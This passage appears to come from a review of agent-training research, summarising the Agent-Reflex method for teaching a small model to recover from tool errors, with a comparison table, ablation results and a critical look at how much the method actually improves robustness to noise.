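In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model more directly to recover from mistakes. They built 557 simulated tool environments and made the tools fail in ways they had observed in 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. An analyser model then compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 lessons on how to recover.

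The lessons then produced three kinds of training example for Qwen3 8B:

- The environment returns to the moment just before the first error, and the model continues with the lesson in view.
- The model restarts the whole task with the lesson in view.
- A simulated user corrects the model after its error, and the model continues.

Dong and colleagues kept only runs that an automatic checker confirmed as successful as training data. They removed the lesson from the stored prompt, so the model had to learn to recover without it. They then used reinforcement learning, with some tools still failing at random. This rewarded the model for completing the task and also favoured actions to which the model assigned a higher probability when given the relevant lesson.

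The table compares this method with others that use the same base model. NoisyAgent trains the model with unreliable tools but without lessons, and Agent-World trains it in many simulated environments. The first column of scores is the average over five tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench. AgentNoiseBench adds tool failures and difficult users.

| Method | Five benchmarks | τ²-bench | AgentNoiseBench |
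|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.2 | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion, prompt only | 44.7 | 34.5 | 13.7 |
| NoisyAgent | 43.4 | 42.8 | 25.9 |
| Agent-World | 53.6 | 54.6 | not reported |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 62.1 | 29.1 |

Agent-Reflex clearly improved the model, much more than prompting it to reflect did. It is less clear that Agent-Reflex made the model resistant to noise. Noise lowered its τ²-bench score by 16.2 points, from 62.1 to 45.9, but lowered NoisyAgent's by only 5.2, from 42.8 to 37.6. Agent-Reflex still scored higher under noise because it started from a higher score.

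The ablations removed one part at a time, and removing the examples that resume just before an error had the largest effect, lowering the score on noisy τ²-bench tasks from 45.9 to 41.3. No ablation removed all the reflective training together, so the total contribution of reflection is unknown. The lessons also drew on runs by much larger models, whereas ROFT used only the model's own explanations.

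All three training methods were applied to models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models could still recover better from failures. On the τ²-bench part of AgentNoiseBench, tool failures lowered GPT-5.2's score from 81 to 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73 to 57. A shop that pays to use such a model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it can test what its agent does when the refund tool times out.
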